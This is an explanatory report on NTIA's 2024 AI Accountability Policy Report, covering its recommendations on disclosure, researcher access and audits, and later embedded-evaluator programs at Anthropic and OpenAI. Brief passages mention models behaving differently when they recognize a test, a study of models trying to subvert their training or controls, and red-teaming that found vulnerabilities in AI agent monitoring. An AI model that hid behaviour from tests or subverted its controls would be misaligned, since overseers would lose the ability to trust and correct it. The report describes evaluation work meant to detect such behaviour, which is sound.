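# The NTIA AI Accountability Policy Report of March 2024

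## How the report was made and what it recommends

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* in March 2024. Ellen P. Goodman, the principal author, wrote it with NTIA staff. The report makes eight recommendations to the US government for holding companies accountable for their AI systems. Goodman had already written on the subject in a 2023 law review article with Julia Trehu, which coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak audit criteria to make a system look better than it is.

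NTIA belongs to the Commerce Department and advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA (2023) describes its programs as largely about broadband access, radio spectrum and public safety communications. NTIA does not regulate AI companies, and no company or agency has to follow the report's advice.

### The request for comment

NTIA began the work on 13 April 2023 by publishing a request for public comment (RFC) in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2023). The request had 34 questions and a deadline of 12 June. According to the accompanying announcement, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), the aim was to find policies that would create "earned trust" in AI systems, meaning trust based on evidence, such as audit results, rather than on a company's word.

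NTIA's model was the financial audit. An investor can rely on a company's accounts because an outside accountant has checked them under common rules, and NTIA hoped similar checks could support claims about AI. NTIA added that financial accountability had itself needed policy and governance to develop. MeriTalk's *NTIA Wants Input on AI Accountability Policies* reported a second comparison, with safety inspections of food and cars.

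The comparison to financial auditing was more a hope than a description of AI auditing in 2023. In its Federal Register notice, NTIA contrasted the fairly uniform practices of financial auditing with the very mixed standards for environmental and social reporting, and expected AI auditing to be mixed too, at least in the near term. It also warned that an audit with too narrow a scope could create a false sense of assurance. "Assessment" often meant a company's internal review of its system, and "audit" an outside review against accepted benchmarks, but neither word had a standard definition.

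Goodman treats audits as one kind of independent evaluation, which is any assessment by a party outside the company that built or deployed the system. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to make it fail, can be another. NTIA relied on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, for the meaning of "trustworthy." NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) of January 2023 lists attributes of trustworthy AI, including reliability, safety, privacy and the management of harmful bias.

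Several of the 34 questions concerned choices that later shaped the report. NTIA asked where in the supply chain accountability efforts should focus, whether measures should vary with risk, and whether regulation should be specific to each sector, apply to all sectors, or combine the two. It also asked whether accountability mechanisms might hinder the development of trustworthy AI or unduly hurt the competitiveness of US developers.

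### Who answered, and what NTIA left out

NTIA counted roughly 1,447 written comments just after the deadline. Goodman says that there were over 1,440 unique comments and that an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, and about 175 came from organizations or people writing in an institutional role. Of these 175, 48% came from industry, including trade associations, 37% from nonprofit advocacy groups, and 15% from academic and other research bodies. A few elected and other government officials also wrote in.

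Goodman seldom says how many commenters held a view. She describes the areas of agreement as "significant plurality (if not majority) sentiments", and most of the comments she cites by name came from organizations or research groups. A phrase such as "commenters generally support" is therefore best read as describing the 175 institutional comments.

The individuals' main worry was instead the use of copyrighted work to train generative AI. About 47% of them, or nearly 600 people, objected that developers were doing this without the owners' consent, or without paying or crediting them. Some wanted a rule against using work unless the copyright holder had opted in. Other individuals feared that malicious actors would exploit AI or that weak controls would let it harm people. A third group doubted the credibility of the people building AI and making policy for it.

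Copyright was the most common complaint from individuals, but the report makes no recommendation specifically about it. The closest it comes is a call for research into tools that could show what material a system was trained on. The US Copyright Office had opened its own inquiry in August 2023, and the Patent and Trademark Office was preparing recommendations on intellectual property under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Goodman notes that stakeholders were deeply divided over opt-in rules and payment, and declines to take up the merits while those offices were at work, which is defensible.

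NTIA also left models whose weights are openly available out of the report. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Executive Order 14110 required a separate Commerce Department report on the most capable of these models, and NTIA had opened a second consultation for it in February 2024.

More than 90% of the organizations stressed data protection, and Goodman calls for a comprehensive federal privacy law, but the eight recommendations do not include one.

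### The accountability chain

Goodman describes accountability as a chain with three links. The first is information about an AI system, which comes from the documentation a company keeps, what it discloses, and the access it gives outsiders. The second is evaluation, including audits and red-teaming, which depends on that information. The third is consequences, which can come from courts, regulators or customers. Goodman writes, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable," and calls the first two links accountability inputs because they achieve little unless somebody acts on them.

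Suppose an employer buys a tool that helps choose among job applicants. The employer needs to know whether the people in the tool's training data resemble its own applicants, and what the vendor did to guard against bias. The vendor has that information and needs to share it. Goodman uses the case only to illustrate this gap in knowledge, but it can be extended to show how an audit would work and what could follow. An outside auditor tests the tool on data that match the employer's applicants and compares the results with the vendor's claims, or with employment discrimination law. If the vendor discloses nothing, the auditor may have only the tool's outputs to go on. If the tool does badly, the employer can stop using it, a regulator can open a case, or a rejected applicant can sue. If none of them can do anything, the vendor loses little by ignoring a bad audit.

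Information also has to get back to the company that built the system. Goodman gives the example of an image generator. Its developer cannot reduce the harm from deepfakes without learning how others have adapted the tool and what went wrong when they used it.

Goodman concentrates on information and evaluation in the report, and leaves much of the work of connecting them to consequences for later.

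### The eight recommendations

NTIA sorted its recommendations under three headings. All of them concern the federal government.

Guidance

1. Agencies should work with stakeholders on guidelines for AI audits and auditors.
2. Agencies should work with stakeholders to improve standard disclosures about AI systems, for example through model cards, which are short structured descriptions of a model.
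3. Agencies should work with stakeholders on recommendations for applying existing liability rules to AI and, as needed, supplementing them.

Support

4. Agencies should invest in the people, technical infrastructure, access tools and international standards work that evaluation requires.
5. Agencies should conduct and fund research on testing AI, on tools for giving researchers access, and on ways to trace where content came from.

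Regulatory requirements

6. Agencies should require, as needed, independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk models and systems.
7. The government should strengthen its capacity to deal with AI risks that cut across sectors, which could include keeping registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits.
8. The government should require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance for the AI they use in that work.

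Two hedges in this list affect how much the recommendations require. The first, "as needed", qualifies the recommendations on liability and on required evaluations. NTIA does not say who decides when the need exists, or by what test. Goodman explains that high-risk systems, meaning those likely to harm people's rights or safety, should face mandatory evaluation or certification "in some circumstances". She concedes that it is difficult to say what counts as high risk without a specific use in mind. She points to a promising start in draft guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The draft listed uses of AI that agencies should presume to affect rights or safety. Still, an agency could claim to be following recommendation 6 whether it ordered audits of a single class of system or none at all.

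The other hedge is "existing and/or new authorities", which appears in the full wording of the recommendations on audit guidelines, disclosure and required evaluations. Authorities are an agency's legal powers. An agency can act at once if its existing powers are enough, but otherwise it generally has to wait for Congress. Goodman says legislation could speed up the work on disclosure but is not necessary. For required evaluations, she says only that some agencies already have the power and others may need it, and the recommendation does not name either group. Some vagueness is to be expected because the NTIA cannot give other agencies new powers, but it leaves companies unsure whether they will face a compulsory audit.

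NTIA told policymakers that they could adopt the recommendations independently. That makes the list easier to use, but it doesn't fit well with the idea of an accountability chain. A government could adopt every recommendation under guidance and support, and get better disclosures and more auditors, without creating any new consequence for failing an evaluation. Recommendation 3 is the only one directly about liability, and it is a request for agencies to make further recommendations.

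### How the comments shaped the design

The easiest decision was to make obligations rise with risk. Commenters from the software industry to academic researchers supported this, and Goodman adopts it, using the commenter Guardian Assembly's phrase "baseline plus". Every system must meet a basic standard of assurance, and riskier systems must meet extra requirements.

Despite this agreement, commenters differed over what makes a system risky. Many focused on use and wanted extra scrutiny for systems that affect people's rights or safety. Others, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, focused on capability and proposed special requirements for the most powerful models. A simple program that screens job applicants is high risk only under the first approach, and a very powerful model that nobody has yet deployed is high risk only under the second.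 Goodman says that tiers should reflect both risks and capabilities, but doesn't rank the two. Recommendation 6 leans toward use because it defines high risk by the setting in which a system operates, though it also covers whole classes of model.

Commenters disagreed about whether responsibility for a system should fall mainly on developers, who build a model or system, or deployers, who use it in a particular setting. The argument for focusing on developers is that their decisions affect everyone downstream, and that they know things about the system that nobody else does. Those who favored focusing on deployers argued that harm depends heavily on context. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that regulators should focus on the companies that operate algorithms, because those companies make the decisions that matter most to society. Deployers can also retrain a model in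 ways that make it safer or more dangerous, or use it for purposes its developer never intended.

Goodman agrees with the many commenters who wanted responsibility to cover an AI system's whole life, and says that developers and deployers must share the duty to provide information and evaluations. Developers should tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers should report back on changes and actual effects. This seems right, since neither side has all the relevant knowledge, but it doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to each company when a retrained model causes harm. Goodman says that question needs attention elsewhere. The problem is hardest for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so a developer may have little idea how its model will be used.

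Commenters broadly agreed that AI rules should fit the sector, because the dangers of AI in a hospital differ from those in a bank. They disagreed about whether sector regulators needed a central body above them, and what kind. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, wanted to rely on existing regulators and equip them for AI. Google DeepMind described a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central agency such as NIST would guide the sector regulators. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, suggested considering a new independent agency or a cabinet-level post, and Microsoft endorsed a new regulator to license foundation models.

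Goodman accepts the case for a central capacity because some risks appear in every sector and not every sector regulator has the expertise to deal with them. NTIA therefore recommended one that would develop baseline requirements and support the specialist agencies, which would add requirements for their own fields. It did not say whether this should be a new body or part of an existing one, which was the most contested part of the question.

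NTIA supported mandatory audits for high-risk systems, despite objections from commenters who wanted evaluation to stay voluntary. Its eight recommendations don't include a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could try out new systems under supervision with some relief from the usual rules. Groups as different as the Future of Privacy Forum and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had asked for sandboxes.

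## Disclosure and access for researchers

Information about an AI system is the first link in Goodman's chain, and she distinguishes two ways for it to leave a company. The company can publish documents, or outsiders can examine the system themselves. She recommends a mix of the two, some of it required and some voluntary. Because developers keep changing their systems, she wants them to keep published documents current and says outsiders may need continuing access.

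NTIA titled recommendation 2 "Disclosure and access," but its text deals only with disclosure. The proposals on access are in recommendations 4 and 5.

### What companies publish

Goodman describes four kinds of document, which suit different readers.

- A datasheet describes a dataset: why someone assembled it, what it contains, how they collected it and what they recommend using it for. The employer in Goodman's hiring example would need one.
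- A model card covers a single model's intended uses, the unintended but predictable ones, and how well the model performs for different groups of people and in different settings. Google DeepMind thought cards could help developers, users and regulators, and Mozilla saw them as a starting point for a regulator's investigation.
- A system card describes a whole product, which may combine several models. It can follow a real input step by step until the system produces a ranking or a prediction. OpenAI favored analysis at this level because a product's effects also depend on usage policies and on monitoring for abuse.
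- A "nutrition label" gives the general public the most important facts in a short, fixed format, like the label on packaged food.

One document can't serve all these readers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told NTIA that long model and system cards were important but did not meet the needs of users or of the people a system affects. Goodman proposes publishing at several levels of detail, and perhaps relying on intermediaries to interpret the technical versions.

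By 2023 many developers were publishing such documents voluntarily. Google, Meta and OpenAI all cited the same 2019 paper on model cards, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, as their guide. Goodman compared their documents and found that they varied widely. In its card for the language model LLaMA, Meta broke down the training data by source, including 67% from CCNet, a collection of web text, and 4.5% from the code-hosting site GitHub. A few months later, in its card for Llama 2, Meta described the data only as a "new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from Meta's own products. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had used public and licensed data, but withheld the model's architecture and size, the computing power used in training, and how it had built the dataset.

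Google's model card for PaLM 2 covered uses and limitations but included little about training data, and Google published nothing comparable for Bard, the chatbot that ran on PaLM 2. The BigScience research project disclosed much more about BLOOMZ, publishing a short model card, a detailed card on the data sources and a paper on the training method.

These models are now old, but the comparison shows why NTIA wanted standard disclosures. A buyer can't easily compare two models if one card focuses on architecture and the other on data. A reader also can't tell whether a company left out information to hide it or because it didn't have it. The accounting firm PwC called the lack of a standard reporting framework one of the greatest barriers to AI accountability.

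Goodman's evidence arguably supports a stronger measure than recommendation 2. Three of the companies already used the same template, and Meta disclosed less in its second card than in its first. A common format does little if companies can leave any part of it blank. Goodman says the government may have a role in shaping standard disclosures, as it did with food labels. In recommendation 2, however, NTIA only supports guidance from NIST and suggests that commitments from government contractors could help spread it. Under recommendation 6, agencies could require disclosure in particular sectors.

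Some commenters thought compulsory disclosure could do harm. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, warned that disclosure requirements could expose trade secrets and discourage companies from using their own data. The law firm DLA Piper argued that a more transparent model is easier for bad actors to manipulate. In reply, Goodman proposes matching the disclosure to the audience, so that a company might report a large training run to the government in confidence and give the public a summary.

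Companies also need to keep unpublished records, since an auditor may want them years later. DLA Piper suggested keeping them for three years after a system goes out of use, and a group of music industry organizations wanted at least seven. Goodman agrees that companies should keep records for some years afterward but doesn't say how many.

Later measurements show little sign of steady improvement in voluntary disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on questions such as whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labor. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten leading developers averaged 37 in October 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

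The size of the fall is uncertain. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original questions and the first to include Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which may have pulled the average down. The added companies can't explain the drops at Meta and Mistral, but the new questions might partly explain them. Developers were most secretive about training data and computing power, both of which OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, which matches Goodman's complaint about disclosure at a company's discretion.

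### AI use, incidents and registers

Companies publish model cards when they release a model, but some of the most useful information comes later. Goodman wants people to know when an AI system is making or shaping a decision about them. New York City already required employers that used AI in hiring or promotion to tell job applicants and employees.

She also wants people to recognize AI-generated content. One method is watermarking, in which a developer hides a machine-readable mark in an image, video or text. She sees several obstacles: ensuring that openly available models add the mark is hard, platforms have to agree on how to read it, and an attacker may remove it. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a human made the content.

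An incident database would collect reports of AI systems going wrong. When Goodman wrote, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, was working on one that would cover harms such as discrimination and privacy violations. Goodman argues that a database should also include incidents that harmed no one, because a system can be unsafe even if it hasn't yet caused an accident. Companies have little reason to report their own failures, and she accepts that filling the database could take incentives or legal mandates. Ordinary people would also need an easy way to file reports.

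Registers list systems that are already in use. Connecticut, Texas and California had passed laws requiring inventories of AI or automated decision systems in state government, and federal agencies had begun to publish their own uses of AI online. Microsoft proposed a national register of high-risk systems where nontechnical readers could learn what each system does and what its operator has done to protect people's rights and safety. Goodman raises the idea of a register of audits but warns that registers could expose systems' weaknesses to attackers. NTIA does not say whether companies would have to contribute to the federal registries it suggests in recommendation 7.

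### Levels of access

Companies decide what goes into the documents they publish, so an outsider who wants to check those documents needs access to the system itself. Researchers can attack a public chatbot without permission, but Goodman says a full assessment will often require the company's cooperation. Commenters named lack of access as one of the main barriers to AI accountability.

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Goodman's examples and those of later evaluators suggest roughly four levels of access, though she doesn't define them formally.

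| What the evaluator can examine | Questions this can help answer |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Does a hiring or lending tool produce unlawfully discriminatory results? |
| Training data and documentation | Do the data resemble the people the system will judge? Do they include personal information or copyrighted work? |
| The model's internals, with the ability to retrain it | What could someone do with the model after stealing it or removing its safeguards? |
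| The company's decisions and controls | Who decides on a release, and does the company monitor every use of the model, including its own? |

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued to NTIA for access to models' internals. The center said that testing a model only as its developer intends people to use it is not enough, because someone who stole the model could retrain it. Auditors would need the resources to simulate what a thief could do.

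The argument for examining the company as well as the model has grown stronger since 2024. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticizes the practice of giving outsiders only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, says some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as how it responds when monitoring detects something worrying, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

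Access to a company's internal systems lets researchers find vulnerabilities that they could not find by prompting a public chatbot. For example, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

### The risks of giving access

Researchers who test a system without permission risk a lawsuit. The company might claim that they infringed copyright, broke its terms of service by collecting data automatically, or got around its technical controls. The Supreme Court's reading of the main federal anti-hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) may protect some of this work, but Goodman notes that the case has not fully removed researchers' fears.

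Some commenters proposed a safe harbor, a legal rule that would shield researchers from liability if they met certain conditions, such as acting in good faith. Mozilla researchers also wanted protection from retaliation for publishing unfavorable results. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a group of experts, suggested a narrow safe harbor covering both researchers and industry.

NTIA did not recommend a safe harbor. Goodman says only that the options deserve thorough study, with input from people affected by AI as well as those who would be protected, and notes that few commenters addressed the subject. She acknowledges in her explanation of recommendation 3, on liability, that independent evaluation may depend on legal protection for researchers. This seems too cautious, because studies that need only a system's inputs and outputs can often proceed without the company's help, so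 fear of a lawsuit may be the main thing stopping them.

Access also creates security risks for the company. An outsider could leak trade secrets or reveal how the company prevents misuse. One remedy is an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher send queries to a model without holding a copy of it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, proposed a research API with several tiers that would give more trusted researchers deeper access. It wanted to connect the API to the National AI Research Resource, a planned public pool of computing power and data. Goodman adds that someone should vet researchers and monitor what they do.

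Tiered access requires someone to decide which researchers to trust, and if the company decides, it can keep out its critics. The European Union's Digital Services Act limits that choice by requiring very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. NTIA's eight recommendations don't include an equivalent duty for AI companies.

Giving evaluators access to personal data puts people's privacy at risk. A researcher testing whether a lending system discriminates, for example, may need personal information about loan applicants. Goodman says researchers can usually limit the risk by collecting less data, obscuring sensitive details before storing them, and following the rules of an ethics review board. Privacy-enhancing technologies can reduce the risk further, in some cases by letting a researcher analyze records without seeing them.

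### Evaluators inside AI companies

The Alignment Research Center's 2023 comment also cited the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city, as a working model of deep access. Goodman mentions the comparison briefly, and NTIA made no recommendation about it.

The idea came up again in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage from the pledge in which Amodei gives banking supervisors as a precedent. He doesn't mention NTIA or the 2023 comment in that passage, and bank supervision is well enough known that he could have thought of it independently. METR does appear to have grown out of the Alignment Research Center, since its blog is still available at the center's web address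 for evaluations.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the terms. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic likened the arrangement to resident examiners in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

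A METR report published on 5 November shows how much those redactions can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff, who took no payment, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore knew METR's conclusion, and knew that much of the support for it was missing, but could not fully check the reasoning.

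The comparison with banking also has limits. Before Anthropic announced the terms, SE Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Funding raises a further question about independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

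OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access appears to be narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks of work starting in early December and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. It does not cite NTIA's report. Transluce will study a handful of models, including their raw written reasoning, and some of OpenAI's private tests. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

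OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap if Apollo Research is right about the risks of internal use. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, in which a team of six spends four months studying whether models try to subvert their own training or controls. The team has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work.

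Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Both companies' programs provide the deeper access with safeguards that Goodman called for, but only to evaluators the companies admit, so they do not help a university researcher who wants to test a hiring tool.

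## Independent evaluations and audits

An evaluator with access to a system also needs criteria for judging it. Goodman distinguishes between checking whether a company's claims about its system are true and judging the system by outside criteria, such as whether it discriminates unlawfully. She expects auditors to disclose their criteria in either case.

Claims about a system are easier to check because they are often either true or false. Suppose a vendor advertises that its hiring tool agrees with trained interviewers 90% of the time. An auditor can run the tool on interviews that people have already scored and count the matches. If the figure is 70%, the claim is false, and a regulator can act under existing consumer protection law against false claims without deciding how accurate a hiring tool ought to be. Trail of Bits, a computer security firm, told NTIA that audits should test verifiable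 claims rather than compare systems with accepted benchmarks.

Companies choose which claims they make, so an audit that checks only those claims can miss other problems. A vendor that claims only that its hiring tool saves recruiters time could pass such an audit even if the tool rejects qualified applicants from one group. Goodman therefore treats checking claims as the minimum. Under recommendation 1, agencies would help write guidelines for audits that also apply criteria independent of the company's claims.

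### What an audit should examine

Goodman suggests five elements for an audit, and says the first is enough if the aim is only to check claims. For a hiring tool, they would lead to questions like these:

- Claims: does the tool do what the vendor says, for this employer's jobs and applicants?
- Acceptable risk: has the vendor reduced the risk of discrimination and other harms far enough for everyone the tool affects?
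- Data quality: where did the training data come from, and do they cover people like these applicants? A tool that learned from past hiring decisions may have learned past prejudices.
- Process controls: did the vendor consult workers and applicants, and does anyone monitor the tool's results and fix new problems? Does someone with enough authority, who neither built nor runs the tool, review it?
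- Communication: do applicants know that the employer is using AI, and are the vendor's records good enough for an auditor to answer the other questions?

Acceptable risk is probably the hardest of these to judge. In a hypothetical example, the tool selects 30% of applicants from group A (60 of 200) and 20% from group B (36 of 180), so group B's selection rate is about 0.67 times group A's. If the tool were equally likely to select people from both groups, a gap this wide would appear by chance only two or three times in 100, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

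A technical standard could prescribe every step of this calculation, and two auditors who followed it would both report 0.67. Someone would still have to choose a cutoff to determine whether 0.67 is acceptable. The 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool falls below that cutoff, but would have met it by selecting eight more people from group B.

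The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that a standard for bias audits may have to say how much variation between groups is permissible, which is a judgment about policy and values. Goodman agrees that standards organizations may not be equipped to make such judgments. Complying with a standard that only explains how to measure a risk doesn't show that a company has managed the risk acceptably. She concludes that law or regulation has to set the acceptable limits. Otherwise, a vendor could truthfully advertise that an auditor had tested its tool under an international standard without disclosing how much the results varied between groups.

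### The shortage of standards

In 2024 there were few agreed standards for AI audits. PwC argued that readers can learn little from the word "audit" about how much work the auditor did unless it refers to accepted standards. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop a standard, which is slow compared with the pace of change in AI.

Industry also dominates standards-setting, and taking part is expensive. Goodman calculated that buying the standards that commenters had cited would cost more than $1,700. At least one standard was closed to outsiders during drafting. This is a poor way to settle questions about fairness, and Goodman wants the government to help civil society groups and affected people take part.

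In the longer term, she proposes a common core of audit standards, with added modules for particular sectors or for foundation models. Until these standards exist, auditors should disclose their methods and the criteria for their independence. The government can also test some systems itself. NIST has measured the accuracy of commercial facial recognition since 2002, and has found that differences in accuracy by race and gender were common across algorithms.

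### The dispute over mandatory audits

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions, asked for mandatory audits because it considered self-certification too weak to protect workers. Anthropic asked for mandatory adversarial testing before release. The Centre for the Governance of AI wanted outside audits of foundation models and their developers' governance, before and after deployment.

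The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable preferred voluntary measures. The HR Policy Association, which represents human resources executives, opposed compulsory outside audits of employment tools for now. It argued that mature standards for evaluating bias did not exist and that audits might violate intellectual property rights. The Chamber put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars." The Certification Working Group, another commenter, replied that audits cost little compared with developing a system. Both could be right, since an audit that the developer of a leading foundation model could easily afford could ruin a small company.

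Some commenters proposed compromises. BSA, a software industry group, supported requiring companies to conduct their own impact assessments. PwC suggested requiring companies either to disclose an outside assessment or to state that they had done no accountability work. PwC's proposal would have been inexpensive and did not depend on agreed standards, but NTIA did not adopt it.

For present systems, OpenAI favored voluntary commitments on testing before deployment, tracing where content came from, and trust and safety. But for future generations of the most capable foundation models, it supported licensing, under which a developer would need the government's permission to create the model. Engine, which represents startups, warned that mandatory licensing would build a "regulatory moat" around large companies. This warning is worth taking seriously because OpenAI and Microsoft both supported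 licensing and could afford it more easily than a new competitor. Goodman says policymakers have to balance the benefits of proof before release against the need to let new companies in. NTIA did not recommend licenses, but asked for further consideration of certification before release for certain high-risk systems.

NTIA sided with those who wanted mandatory audits, but only for high-risk systems and only "as needed." Goodman concedes that requiring audits of every high-risk system may not be feasible yet, so some requirements may have to start later. She also argues that requirements would help the field mature. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about missing standards, because few people will train as auditors if no company has to hire them. But companies and auditors need to know when a requirement will start, and NTIA proposed no date.

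To keep costs down, Goodman collects four suggestions from commenters:

- A single board could develop audit standards, so that each sector doesn't pay to write its own.
- Auditors could put specific questions to a company's data without obtaining all of it.
- Audits could build on assessments that companies already do internally.
- Trade associations or the government could help companies comply.

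She gives no estimate of how much any of these would save.

The Center for Data Innovation rejected the whole approach on the day NTIA published the report. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) quotes Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the center, who said US policy should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers." She considered voluntary frameworks more adaptable and effective. Omaar is right that audits use skilled labor, but her statement doesn't explain what would make a company fix a harmful system when the fix costs money and the people harmed are not its customers.

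### Who would do the auditing

Even supporters of mandatory audits accepted that there were too few people to do them. Anthropic told NTIA that expertise in red-teaming was concentrated inside private AI companies. Auditors also lack test data and computing power. They may need data on many kinds of borrowers to find out whether a lending tool discriminates, and testing a large model takes a lot of computing power.

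Recommendations 4 and 5 address these shortages. Under recommendation 4, the government would pay for training, test datasets and computing power, and offer prizes and bounties to people who find flaws in AI systems. It would also hire staff who can evaluate AI. Goodman wants the government to be a backstop in case private auditors do poor work. Recommendation 5 would fund research on reliable ways to measure what models can do and how safe they are, building on investments at NIST and the National Science Foundation. Much of this depends on funding from Congress.

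Auditors can struggle to be independent because the company being audited usually chooses and pays them. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that companies may avoid rigorous auditors. Some commenters wanted to borrow the definition of independence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which governs financial auditors. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, independence depends partly on what other services the auditor sold the company in the previous 12 months. Such rules remove some conflicts of interest, but an auditor with no other ties to a client still wants to be hired again. Data & Society, a research institute, suggested finding other sources of funding for auditors. METR dealt with the problem at Anthropic by taking no payment.

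Certification could help buyers identify competent auditors. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that provides AI audit services, wanted certified auditors to meet standards of expertise and ethics and to be liable for false assurance. Goodman supports certification but warns that strict credentials could shrink the already small supply of auditors and exclude useful people. Looser rules would produce more auditors but perhaps worse audits. She suggests that openness about methods and goals may be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials. Confidentiality agreements can weaken that check by preventing red-teamers from publishing their findings.

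### How far the comparison with financial auditing holds

NTIA's original model was the financial audit, and Goodman describes the institutions behind it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the accounting rules for US companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, recognizes those rules as authoritative. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, supervised by the SEC, registers audit firms, inspects their work and punishes misconduct.

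Congress created the oversight board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the energy company Enron and other large companies collapsed or had to correct their accounts. Accountants already had long-standing professional standards, and the SEC had recognized the private board's accounting rules since 1973. This history suggests that AI audits will also need someone to inspect the auditors. Commenters proposed an AI equivalent of the oversight board, and Goodman lists the idea among those worth considering, but none of the report's eight recommendations calls for one.

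The comparison with financial auditing is weaker on what auditors examine. A financial auditor reviews claims that a company's management has made and certified under established rules, so the work is closer to checking an AI vendor's claims than to deciding whether its system is fair. A fairness audit must also consider where the customer will use the system. The beneficiaries differ too, since an investor who distrusts a company's accounts can sell the shares, while a job applicant usually can't choose which tool the employer uses.

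AI auditing in 2024 resembled the auditing of companies' environmental and social records because its standards were mixed. Auditors in that field often examine a company's procedures when they can't measure the outcomes, and Goodman thinks AI auditors might do the same. This is risky because a company can follow good procedures and still sell a harmful product.

Medical device regulation is another model. The Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into three classes by risk, and makers of most devices in the highest class need its approval before selling them. Makers can't choose a lenient reviewer because the government does the review. Goodman thinks policymakers should consider similar reviews for high-risk AI, though she notes that even a duty to notify the government before sale could slow development.

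### A mandate in practice: New York City

In July 2023, before NTIA published its report, New York City began enforcing a law that requires AI audits. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarizes the law. An employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Employers that break the law face civil penalties.

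In December 2025, the office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published its investigation of how well New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the office judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), DiNapoli's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance, while the department had found one. The office made 13 recommendations.

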